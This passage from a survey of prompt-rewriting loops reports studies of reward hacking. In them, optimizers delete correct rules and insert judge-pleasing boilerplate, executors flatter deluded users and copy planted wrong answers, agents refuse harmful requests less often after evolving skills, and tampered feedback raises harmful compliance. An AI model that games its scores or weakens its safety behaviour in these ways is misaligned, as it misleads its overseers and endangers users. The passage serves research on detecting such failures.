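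Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) note in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that, for language tasks, such bounds guarantee nothing with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They improved the bound by first telling the language model what the prompt was for, which makes suitable prompts more probable. A ProTeGi search that minimised this bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. The guaranteed maximum was 46.8%, not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. A search for accuracy alone found a longer prompt with a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% against 11.2%). This fits the idea that shorter prompts overfit less, though it is one comparison on one dataset.

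### How large are the gaps in practice?

GEPA's prompts are often a page long, so these bounds are of little use for them. Hu and Tang measured the gap directly by running GEPA with either 16 or 256 validation tasks and testing the resulting prompts on 600 new ones. They used a small Qwen model as the executor and a larger one as the optimizer. In TREC, the executor sorts questions into 50 types, and in Banking77 it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 topics. The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over five searches.

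| Task and starting prompt | 16 tasks: validation gain | 16 tasks: gain on new tasks | 256 tasks: validation gain | 256 tasks: gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, one sentence | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77, one sentence | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, one sentence | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| TREC, earlier GEPA prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77, earlier GEPA prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

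With 16 tasks, validation scores were misleading even for long prompts in ordinary language. But the small validation set did not make GEPA's prompts worse. It used less of the budget, so GEPA could try about ten times as many rewrites. MIPROv2 proposes nearly the same instructions whatever the size of the set, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points to 11.4 with the larger set.

GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so this overstatement does not affect them. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's instructions can generalise better than prompts with worked examples. Their validation sets were mostly much larger than 16 tasks, though the one for AIME had only 45. On IFBench, the validation and test tasks contain different kinds of instruction, so a gap between the two scores isn't due only to luck.

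Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much gain luck alone could have produced in four searches with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two used GEPA and two used SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice added to the prompt. For each winner, they took the score differences from the seed on individual tasks, shifted them to average zero, and used them in 20,000 simulations of picking the best of several equally good candidates.

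| Search | Validation tasks | Candidates | Typical gain from luck | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, maths | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, maths | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last validation gain was larger than luck would typically produce, and it was the only one that carried over to the test set. Even a large validation gain may not carry over, though. With Qwen, SkillOpt gained almost 16 points on the HotpotQA validation set but lost 3 on the test set.

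### What should a report of a gain state?

A trustworthy report gives the scores of the seed and final prompts on tasks that the search never used, the number of those tasks, and a margin of error for the paired difference. The number of candidates and the size of the validation set help readers judge how much the search could have benefited from luck. Readers also need the number of complete searches, because a margin of error for one prompt doesn't show what another search would find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that a report should say what the independent test measures, since that test can also have faults.

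Even a small independent check helps. Hu and Tang scored the seed and the current prompt on 64 unused tasks, which took 128 rollouts, a tenth of the number the 16-task loops used to test candidates. The gains reported by the loops were 10.8 points too high on average, and the check removed this bias. A single estimate from the check was still typically off by 5.7 points, almost as much as the average real gain of 6.2.

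If no unused tasks are left, cross-fitting can at least separate choosing from measuring. The researcher picks the best prompt on one half of the tasks, measures it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages over many random splits. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used this method to check whether 12 searches had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned. The best of the 152 candidates seemed to score 0.021 higher than the returned prompts, but with cross-fitting the difference was −0.001.

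For the furniture shop, if the final prompt corrected nine emails and spoiled three, an adequate report would be:

We ran one search, which compared three prompts on 50 validation emails. On 50 other emails, which our staff had sorted and the search had not used, the original prompt got 35 right and the new one got 41. The new prompt corrected nine errors and introduced three. The gain is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 25.

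## What happens when the score is wrong?

A prompt-rewriting loop tends to make an error in its score worse, because it keeps the prompts that benefit from the error and builds later prompts on them. Testing on more tasks reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct this kind of error. A score can also be accurate but incomplete. In several experiments, agents that got better at ordinary tasks also carried out more harmful requests.

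### Why the error grows

The measured score of a prompt *P* has three parts:

$$\text{score}(P)=q(P)+b(P)+\varepsilon(P)$$

Here *q* is the prompt's real quality, ε is luck, and *b* is the amount by which the scoring method consistently overrates or underrates the prompt. If *b* is the same for every prompt, the error does no harm because the ranking stays correct. If *b* varies between prompts, the loop selects for a high *b* as well as a high *q*.

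Suppose the furniture shop's staff put 10 of 100 old emails in the wrong folder. If the mistakes were random, no sensible rule would reproduce them, and every good prompt would lose about ten points. But if all ten were invoice requests wrongly filed under Other, a prompt that sends invoice requests to Billing could score at most 90, while one that sends them to Other could score 100. The loop would favour the wrong rule, and later prompts would inherit it. If the same staff labelled the test set, it wouldn't reveal the problem.

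A single wrong reward can be enough to make an agent behave badly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that consulted a record of its past cases and their ratings. The agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. Then the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply, though the test had only ten queries.

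### Early evidence from essay editing

Researchers described this problem in 2024 as in-context reward hacking, meaning reward hacking that happens while a model responds to feedback, without any change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model acted as both author and judge, revising 23 college application essays five times each using its own scores and comments. Human readers scored the essays by the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

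With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. A copy of the judge that was given only the finished essay produced scores close to the human ones. When the author and judge were given different amounts of the earlier exchange, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the author and judge to make the same mistakes.

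### Four ways a score can fail

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026), a field report, is the most detailed record from working prompt-rewriting loops. It covers ten sets of test cases, nine for reviewing contracts and other business documents and one for rating software. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, though the catalogue has twelve entries, and groups them by whether they come from the judge, the program around it, the reference answers, or the optimizer's response to the score.

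The judge was too lenient in the software tests, where it rated projects from 1 to 5. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so the program would eventually crash under steady use. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program discarded every error message, which the judge described as defensive programming. The judge had detected the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to read more carefully would not have helped.

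The second kind of failure occurred in an early loop that rewrote the judge's own prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. Without the guide, the judge wrote prose with no ratings. The program that collected the ratings found none and silently entered a default of 3 for everything. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop chose the broken prompt. A person discovered the problem in an audit.

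When a judge is lenient, replacing its ratings with a constant 3 can reduce the error. Suppose experts rate five programs 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3, and the judge rates them 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's mean absolute error is 1.4, while a constant 3 has a mean absolute error of 0.6 despite containing no information about the programs.

Errors in the reference answers had a more lasting effect. A program converted human reviewers' comments into labels by looking for a particular phrase. If the phrase was missing, the program marked the contract clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer had said the opposite. One mislabelled agreement lacked required tax clauses. The executor correctly reported the omission, but this counted as a false alarm because the label was wrong. In response, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score even though the rules were correct.

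Wrong reference answers did little harm in Melcer and colleagues' tests, where the loop mostly added general advice. But a contract-review prompt consists largely of specific rules, and a wrong label can make the loop delete one of them.

The fourth kind of failure is reward hacking. In one set of tests, a judge compared the executor's explanations with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the executor got no better at finding defects. In some early runs, perfect scores came from access to the reference answers, and one fell from 100% to 68.1% when Wahi removed it.

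### Attempts to repair the judge

Wahi also tried to correct the lenient judge by rewriting its prompt. The test compared the judge's ratings of 54 software projects with reference ratings over six rounds. The first round measured the original prompt, and the other five tested rewritten versions.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
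| 2 | Stricter definitions of each rating | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum ratings for programs with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum ratings for similar leaks in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last repair clearly helped, and it left the scoring guide unchanged. The judge had been writing its rating before its reasons, so the reasons could only justify a rating it had already given. The GSM8K seed prompt that GEPA failed to repair had the same fault, since it asked for the answer before the working.

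Wahi concludes that fixed constraints on the output work better than more advice about what to value, but the evidence is thin. The final prompt matched the ratings of only three more projects than the original prompt did, and five more than the round before. People rated just 15 of the 54 projects and a model tuned to imitate their ratings rated the other 39, so the table mostly shows how well one model agrees with another.

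The judge had also looked much better during tuning, matching 12 of 15 projects (80%). If it gave those projects the same ratings in the full test, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Overfitting probably explains part of this gap, and the difference between human and model ratings may explain some too.

### How common are these failures?

Wahi's report shows that such failures happen in real use, but not how often. It has one author and covers one family of models. Most of the test sets have fewer than 20 cases, and each result comes from a single run. Wahi recorded problems as they came up instead of searching for them systematically, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the systems are private. Wahi now requires every change to pass fixed mechanical checks, which a later section covers.

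An early version of *SpecBench* (2026), by researchers at the company Weco AI, measured how often loops that rewrite code raised the score on a narrow test without improving the real result. This happened in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and in 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms. Both tasks reward speed or efficiency on the test, so the figures may not carry over to prompts.

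### Weights, selection and prompts

Reward hacking can also come from reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, and from selection, in which a program samples several answers from an unchanged model and returns the one that scores highest. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares these methods with prompt rewriting, using an imaginary model with only five possible outputs:

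| Output | Initial probability | Real quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average quality starts at 0.31. Score A greatly overrates *d* and *e*, which are rare at first, while Score B greatly overrates *a*, which is common and worthless.

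Selection is the easiest method to calculate. Put the outputs in order of score, and let *F*ᵢ be the initial probability of getting output *i* or one that scores lower. If the program samples *n* answers and returns the best, the probability that it returns output *i* is:

$$q_n(i)=F_i^{\,n}-F_{i-1}^{\,n}$$

With score A and eight samples, the average quality rises to 0.68, because the program usually finds *c*, the best output. With 100 samples it often finds *d* or *e* instead, and quality falls to 0.29, below where it started. With 4,096 samples it almost always returns *e*, and quality is 0.10, even though the score has risen throughout.

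To represent weight training, Wahi used a formula that can move probability to any output. The formula for prompts can only shift probability towards *a* or towards *e*, and only by a limited amount. The table shows the average real quality as each method pursues a higher score:

| Method | Score A: highest quality reached | Score A: final quality | Score B: final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
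| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With score A, the limit on the prompt method protects it, because it can't move enough probability to the rare outputs that the score overrates. With score B, the limit gives little protection, because the overrated output is already common. The damage depends on which outputs the score overrates and whether the method can make them much more likely, so none of the three methods is always the safest. These numbers come from formulas, and the limit on prompts is an assumption, so they can't be used to compare real prompts with real training.

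A limit on how far behaviour can move does give a weak guarantee. Let *d* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution of outputs has changed, and let *M* be the difference between the largest and smallest scoring errors. The average amount by which the score overrates the outputs can then change by at most:

$$M\sqrt{d/2}$$

For the best of eight samples, *d* is at most ln 8 − 7/8, or 1.20. With score A, *M* is 1, so the limit is 0.78, but the actual change is 0.10. Reinforcement learning can include a penalty that keeps *d* small. A cap on the length of prompt edits doesn't guarantee that, because one new line can change behaviour a lot.

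Some experimental evidence suggests that training a model's weights finds more exploits than search methods that leave the weights unchanged. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of a set of regulatory loopholes that had since been closed. The search methods did worse with the same number of rollouts. The next section covers Biddulph and Carroll's test of how often the text of a prompt reveals the hack.

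### Tampered feedback

The errors so far have been accidental, but an attacker could also introduce one. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of interfering with a loop: supplying harmful queries and tampering with the feedback. The experiments used TextGrad, with GPT-4.1 as both executor and optimizer, and measured how often the executor complied with harmful requests from a separate test set.

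Harmful queries alone had almost no effect. The compliance rate started at 7% and never exceeded 5% after a rewrite, because the optimizer made the prompt more cautious in response to them. With tampered feedback, the rate reached 54%. A second loop that revised prompts differently was about as vulnerable.

The choice of score mattered even when no one tampered with the feedback. The original score measured helpfulness, but it also seems to have rewarded caution. When Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues replaced it with each of two other scores, harmful queries alone raised the compliance rate by 16 points with one and 18 with the other. A company could therefore weaken its own system by choosing a score that ignores safety.

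A weaker attack, which didn't require access to the real score, raised compliance by 23 points. Clearly marking which text came from users reduced the increase to 7 points without lowering the helpfulness score. These experiments used one model. The figures describe the worst of 50 steps, so they overstate the risk for a prompt chosen at a random step. All the training queries in these runs were harmful. When only a tenth were harmful, the weaker attack raised compliance by 10 points.

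### Do the loops weaken safety behaviour?

A system's safety behaviour can decline even without an attacker or a faulty judge. If a loop scores only harmless tasks, its score doesn't measure how the system responds to harmful requests. In the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest that selecting changes for usefulness alone may gradually make a system less safe, though they don't think usefulness and safety must conflict.

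*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a loop that closely resembles prompt rewriting but revises skills, which are written instructions for recurring jobs that the program adds to the prompt when they seem relevant. One model revised the skills after reading feedback from harmless tasks, and the program chose among the revisions by their scores on other harmless tasks. The loop ran for 100 steps with five small executor models on two benchmarks.

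Success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points. But the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action rose by 4.9 points, and the share it fully completed rose by 5.4. All ten final sets of skills led to more unsafe actions than the sets they started from. Across three benchmarks, adding the starting skills had already raised success on harmless tasks and the rate of unsafe actions by 10.3 points each. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. When given general instructions for household tasks, it recognized the danger but turned the microwave on anyway.

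The extra length of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Agents given relevant skills took unsafe actions on 53.4% of harmful requests, compared with 43.4% for agents given randomly chosen skills and 39.1% for agents given unrelated text of the same length. For one model, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the rate on all three benchmarks.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in agents that saved notes from harmless tasks and consulted them later. All seven models tested complied with harmful requests more often on all three benchmarks. On a web browsing test, the compliance rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. Lengthening the system instructions without adding notes had little effect.

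Part of the increase comes from the agent becoming more competent rather than less cautious. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined household tasks that had changed from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could now complete a harmful task that a technical error had previously blocked. The agent is still more dangerous as a result, but the earlier system was safe partly because it made these errors.

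Shao and colleagues report the largest declines. They used a loop that rewrites an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps and model calls it follows, and scored it only on ordinary programming problems. After 20 rounds, the agent's refusal rate for harmful programming requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless. But the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request may also be the most dangerous. In another test, a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it received strategies distilled from its own earlier work. Telling it to treat the strategies only as reference material raised the rate to 66.9%. Each of these tests used a single model.

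A loop can also improve safety when the score measures it. *SecureForge* (2026) used prompt optimization to reduce security flaws in code written by language models, and GEPA reduced them significantly more than MIPRO did.

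## Can people tell what a prompt does by reading it?

People can usually read the prompts that today's loops produce, and when a loop finds a trick that raises the score, its prompt often describes the trick. Predicting from the text how a model will respond is much harder. In one test, adding a few sentences of trivia to the prompt cut a model's score on a maths competition from 76% to 10%.

### The case for learning in text

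A prompt-rewriting loop doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever it learns has to be in the prompt. If the furniture shop's loop picks up the staff's habit of filing invoice requests under Other, the prompt will probably contain a rule that sends them there, which the owner can notice. Biddulph and Carroll think researchers have paid too little attention to this advantage.

With reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent is reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Biddulph and Carroll point out that some models write no reasoning, and that a model doesn't need to write down a strategy simple enough to carry out in one step. They add that the reasoning covers only one request at a time, so a reader may never see a strategy that applies to rare requests, and that a reader who finds a bad strategy can't remove it by deleting text.

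### Three tasks with a flawed score

Biddulph and Carroll tested the idea on three tasks with scores designed to reward bad behaviour. They ran both GEPA and reinforcement learning on each task, starting from the same open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in turn as GEPA's optimizer.

Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might be a black square beside one option or a piece of fake grading code. The score rewards the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer when there isn't.

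In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about delusional ideas, for example that the streetlights are watching them. Notes on past conversations show whether the user follows AI advice blindly or checks it. The score rewards agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users a sensible reply.

In Word Chain, the executor has to connect two words through common phrases, as "step up your game" connects "step" and "game". It must then list reasons its connections might be invalid. A judge model reads the whole response before scoring the connections, so listing real weaknesses could lower the executor's score.

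The table shows the highest-scoring prompt for each task, using the fake grading code for Hinted MMLU. The intended score measures what the researchers wanted, such as correct answers.

| Task | Score used by the loop | Intended score | Responses that hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Readers need no special training to see what is wrong with these prompts. The Targeted Sycophancy prompt divides users into "The Believer" and "The Skeptic" and forbids the executor to debunk anything a believer says. The Word Chain prompt tells the executor to call every connection valid and never express doubt.

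### How often does the text reveal the hack?

Biddulph and Carroll compared prompts with written reasoning using two measures. The hacking rate is the share of responses that hack, out of those where hacking is possible. Monitor recall is the share of hacks that the text gives away:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{hacked responses whose prompt or reasoning states the hack}}{\text{all hacked responses}}$$

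GPT-5 judged whether the text stated the hack, using a description of the hack to look for. It read the system prompt for runs that used GEPA and the model's reasoning for runs that used reinforcement learning. Two people labelled 120 of the judges' decisions, including some about whether a response had hacked. They agreed with the judges 88% of the time and with each other 93% of the time.

Among models that hacked often, recall was higher for GEPA's prompts than for the reasoning in all three tasks. The size of the gap depends partly on the judge. When Claude Opus 5 judged a sample of the same texts, it disagreed with GPT-5 on 4.2% of the prompts and 18.0% of the reasoning. For the reinforcement-learning models that hacked most in Targeted Sycophancy, recall was 0.45 with GPT-5 as the judge and would be about 0.75 with Claude Opus 5. Reasoning is harder to judge because a model may mention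 a hint and then give the hinted answer without connecting the two.

Three of the four versions of GEPA in these experiments told the optimizer to look for reward hacks, because the optimizers otherwise seemed unlikely to suggest them. This instruction could explain why the hacks appeared in the prompts, so Biddulph and Carroll looked separately at the runs without it. On Hinted MMLU, the results were almost the same. On each of the other tasks, only one run without the instruction reached a hacking rate above 60%. In Word Chain, that run's prompts had a recall of 0.32, compared with 0.93 when the instruction was included and 0.01 for the reasoning.

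Biddulph and Carroll reply that ordinary GEPA still did better than the reasoning, and that being able to ask for hacks is an advantage. That is a good answer for someone looking for flaws in a score. But a company that runs a loop to improve its product won't normally ask for hacks, so the more relevant figure for the company is 0.32, although that comes from a single run.

Recall also leaves out false alarms. Biddulph and Carroll's counts, which include the runs that asked for hacks, show how well GPT-5's reading separated the prompts that caused hacking from those that rarely did:

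| Task | Hacking rate above 20%: prompts flagged | Hacking rate of 20% or less: prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 573 of 576 (99%) | 30 of 56 (54%) |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 34 of 39 (87%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |
| Word Chain | 29 of 60 (48%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |

In Word Chain, readers missed about half the prompts with a hacking rate above 20%. Some of these prompts may contain nothing to find, because the executor tends to be overconfident even when the prompt doesn't encourage it.

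Most of the false alarms in Hinted MMLU involve one kind of hint, a fake earlier conversation in which the executor gave the wrong answer. GEPA's prompts instruct the executor to repeat that answer, but the user's message includes a request not to anchor on the previous response, and the executor often follows that request instead. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the request, the score with one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5 had interpreted the prompt correctly, but the executor didn't reliably follow it.

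### Deleting the hack

To test whether deleting a hack from a prompt works, Biddulph and Carroll gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the hack and told it to remove the hack without changing the rest of the prompt. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt had instructed the executor to affirm trusting users' beliefs and gently reject those of sceptical users. The edited prompt instructed it to gently reject all users' beliefs.

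On all three tasks, the edits lowered the hacking rate and raised the intended score. In Word Chain, the average hacking rate fell from 47% to 25% and the intended score rose from 0.39 to 0.49. The score that GEPA had been raising fell, as is expected when part of it came from hacking.

An editor may not know in advance what the hack is. Biddulph and Carroll repeated the test, telling the editor only that a hack is any strategy that exploits a flaw in the scoring. This worked about as well on two tasks, but in Word Chain the hacking rate stayed at 43%. Gemini had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to an editor who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. Human reviewers could make the same mistake if they see the prompt without the requests it applies to.

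### Shortening the prompt

Long prompts are harder to check because many of their instructions don't affect the score. To find those instructions, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide a prompt into removable pieces and propose combinations to cut. A program scored each shortened version on 100 validation tasks, and Gemini used the results to make new proposals. After 20 rounds, the program returned the versions with the best trade-offs between length and score.

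Prompts could shrink to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of their score, without becoming less likely to state the hack. Some shrank further, such as the Hinted MMLU prompt in the first table, which went from 742 characters to 208 while its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

Shortening can also make a hack less obvious. Another Hinted MMLU prompt tells the executor to look for text that claims to give the correct answer and to use that answer even if it is wrong. The shortened version drops the instruction to use the answer and keeps only the check for such text, followed by a rule about how to format the final answer. A hurried reader could mistake this for formatting instructions, but the prompt still scores 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the original.

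Deleting whatever doesn't affect the score is also risky. If the score covers only harmless requests, a safety rule may look unnecessary.

### What might reinforcement learning find that a prompt leaves out?

In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the score from reinforcement learning. Training may therefore have found strategies that GEPA did not, and these won't appear in any prompt, so a clean prompt is weak evidence that the score has no flaws.

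Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by giving the optimizer answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. This raised the Word Chain score by 0.18 on average. On the other tasks, the score either rose by a smaller amount that could be due to chance or did not rise at all.

A reader of an early version asked how to find out what still hadn't carried over, and suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained and prompted models, using interpretability tools to describe the difference. The reply was that this was worth trying, though it wasn't clear how it would work. The reader also suggested repeating the search from different random starting points to see whether the prompts agree. If only some of the prompts contain a hack, someone who reads just one could easily miss it.

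The gap matters less to a company that uses only the prompt, because a strategy GEPA never found can't affect its system through the prompt.

Biddulph and Carroll also chose hacks that need no written reasoning, which makes them harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning. For complicated exploits, such as cheating on programming tests, they expect prompts to be only about as revealing as reasoning. They tested only one executor, but they expect others to behave similarly because the tasks are easy for a model that has been told the trick.

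### Hacks that the text doesn't describe

A prompt can encourage a hack without mentioning it. Biddulph and Carroll found a few cases, mostly after Gemini had deleted the main description of the hack but left some related wording. One prompt called the executor "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the answer from the fake grading code more often. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the executor began supporting users' delusions with pseudoscience.

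Two reasonable instructions can also conflict. In an early version of Word Chain, some prompts required chains of exactly three words and banned weak connections. When the executor couldn't follow both instructions, it usually used a weak connection and didn't mention that it was weak.

Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice that such wording looks odd or unnecessary. That seems likely for the jargon but less likely for the rules about chains, which look sensible until the reader sees what the executor does with them.

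Selection also doesn't favour prompts that spell out a fault the executor already has. In the same early version of Word Chain, users asked for a critical assessment but didn't explicitly ask for a list of flaws. The executor rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so GEPA's prompts gained little advantage from discouraging criticism. The hack appeared in the prompts only after Biddulph and Carroll made the users' request more forceful.

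Deletions are also easy to miss. The optimizer deleted correct tax rules from Wahi's contract-review prompt, and someone who read only the new version would see nothing wrong with it. The loss becomes visible when the reader compares the two versions.

Automatic screening could make hidden hacks more common. If a loop discards every candidate that a judge flags, only hacks the judge can't recognise will survive. Biddulph and Carroll's experiments don't test this, because they edited the prompts only after the search had finished.

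### Trivia that ruined a maths score

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for prompts that made a model do worse. The prompts could include distractions such as trivia, but they couldn't contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. GEPA searched using AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers tested the result on the 30 problems from 2025, with five attempts at each.

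The normal prompt instructed GPT-5 Mini to answer the question and put its final answer at the end in a set format. GEPA's version kept both instructions and added that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river, and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this version, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers read the responses and found that most ended with the format's placeholder, the words "final answer" in angle brackets, instead of the number. The normal prompt contained the same placeholder but did not cause this problem, so they attribute the failure to the combination of trivia and a strict format. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the trivia made GPT-5 Mini worse at maths.

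A reviewer would probably cut the trivia as pointless, but it is hard to imagine anyone predicting the damage. Running the prompt on a few problems would have shown the damage immediately. An ordinary loop, which tries to raise the score, would also reject such a prompt. The danger in normal use is that a similar interaction could harm outputs on a kind of request that the validation tasks don't include.

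### Readability and predictability

Understanding a prompt doesn't always let people predict its effect. The trivia prompt is easy to read, but its effect was a surprise. People can also predict the effect of some prompts they can't read. *Intriguing properties of language models* describes "evil twins", strings of apparent nonsense that make a model behave as it would with an ordinary prompt. Someone who knows which prompt the string imitates can predict what it does.

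Such strings come from searches that choose tokens for their effect on the model and don't require them to form sentences. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that these searches produce gibberish because the problem is badly posed. They recast it as a question of which prompts are most probable given the answer:

$$P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{answer})\propto P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{prompt})$$

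A search for the most effective string uses only the first factor on the right. The second factor can favour prompts that resemble normal language. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that sampling in this way produces prompts that are both effective and readable.

GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, an earlier account of the experiments, Biddulph expects them to stay readable unless somebody trains the optimizer to write illegible prompts. This readability depends on how the optimizer tends to write, and GEPA's selection rule does not reward it.

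Another reader compared the work to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an older proposal for training models on questions that people can't answer unaided. In that proposal, people would use the learned text themselves to make predictions, so they would soon discover whether they understood it. A GEPA prompt, however, only has to work on the executor. A direct test of predictability would give people two prompts and some requests, ask them to predict how the executor's answers will differ, and compare their predictions with its actual answers. Biddulph and Carroll's judge had an easier task, since it already had a specific hack to look for.

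Scores can't fully replace reading either. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found prompts that changed a model's behaviour without consistently improving its results. For instance, two prompts might lead a model to choose different evidence when checking a claim but still reach the same verdict. A loop that scores only the verdict would rate the prompts equally, even if one led the model to rely on worse evidence. To detect the difference, someone has to decide in advance which behaviour matters and measure it separately.

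## Where are the loops used, and who approves the changes?

By 2026, LinkedIn was using a prompt-rewriting loop in its customer support, and Databricks, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) were offering other companies tools that rewrite prompts. Microsoft and AWS say a developer must approve the changes before release. Databricks lets the user decide whether to require approval, and LinkedIn's account mentions no human approver. An OpenAI guide recommends approval, but its example code runs without it. All of this comes from the companies' own documents, and only LinkedIn's includes detailed results from live use.

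### LinkedIn's customer-support system

LinkedIn's support agent answers questions about the company's products, handles cancellations and passes customers to human teams. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain that revising the prompt by hand for a single line of business could take weeks, while the products and help articles kept changing. Their loop usually runs once a week, but it can also start when the help content changes or monitoring detects a drop in quality. A full cycle takes hours to days. The loop tests candidate prompts on a fixed set of cases, so they don't affect customers at this stage.

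The search works like the genetic version of EvoPrompt, except that the optimizer writes the first population of prompts from the business rules for the product. Mechanical checks and a judge model, GPT-4.1, score the answers to the test cases. Unlike GEPA, the published algorithm has no step in which the optimizer reads failed answers.

The business rules also limit what the search can keep. The program either removes a prompt that breaks a rule or gives it a fitness of zero. If *S*(*P*) is the ordinary score, the loop in effect uses:

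$$\text{fitness}(P)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } P \text{ breaks a business rule}\\ S(P) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A prompt that breaks a rule gets a fitness of zero, so no gain in accuracy can make up for the violation. With a penalty of only five points, a prompt that gained ten points by breaking the rule would still come out ahead. Wang, Tu and colleagues write that the zero score preserves required behaviour "by construction", but that is too strong, because the executor can still fail to follow a rule in its prompt. They also don't explain how the program detects a violation, and the published algorithm omits the check.

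Crossover and mutation were each switched off in turn to test whether the search needs both. The task was to decide whether the agent should search the help articles or send the customer to a consultant. The best single prompt improved from 66.7% to 73.3% accuracy with both operations and did not improve with only one. The table shows the average accuracy of all the prompts in each generation.

| Search | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
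|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations | 62.6% | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Crossover only | 62.6% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Mutation only | 62.6% | 62.6% | 63.3% |

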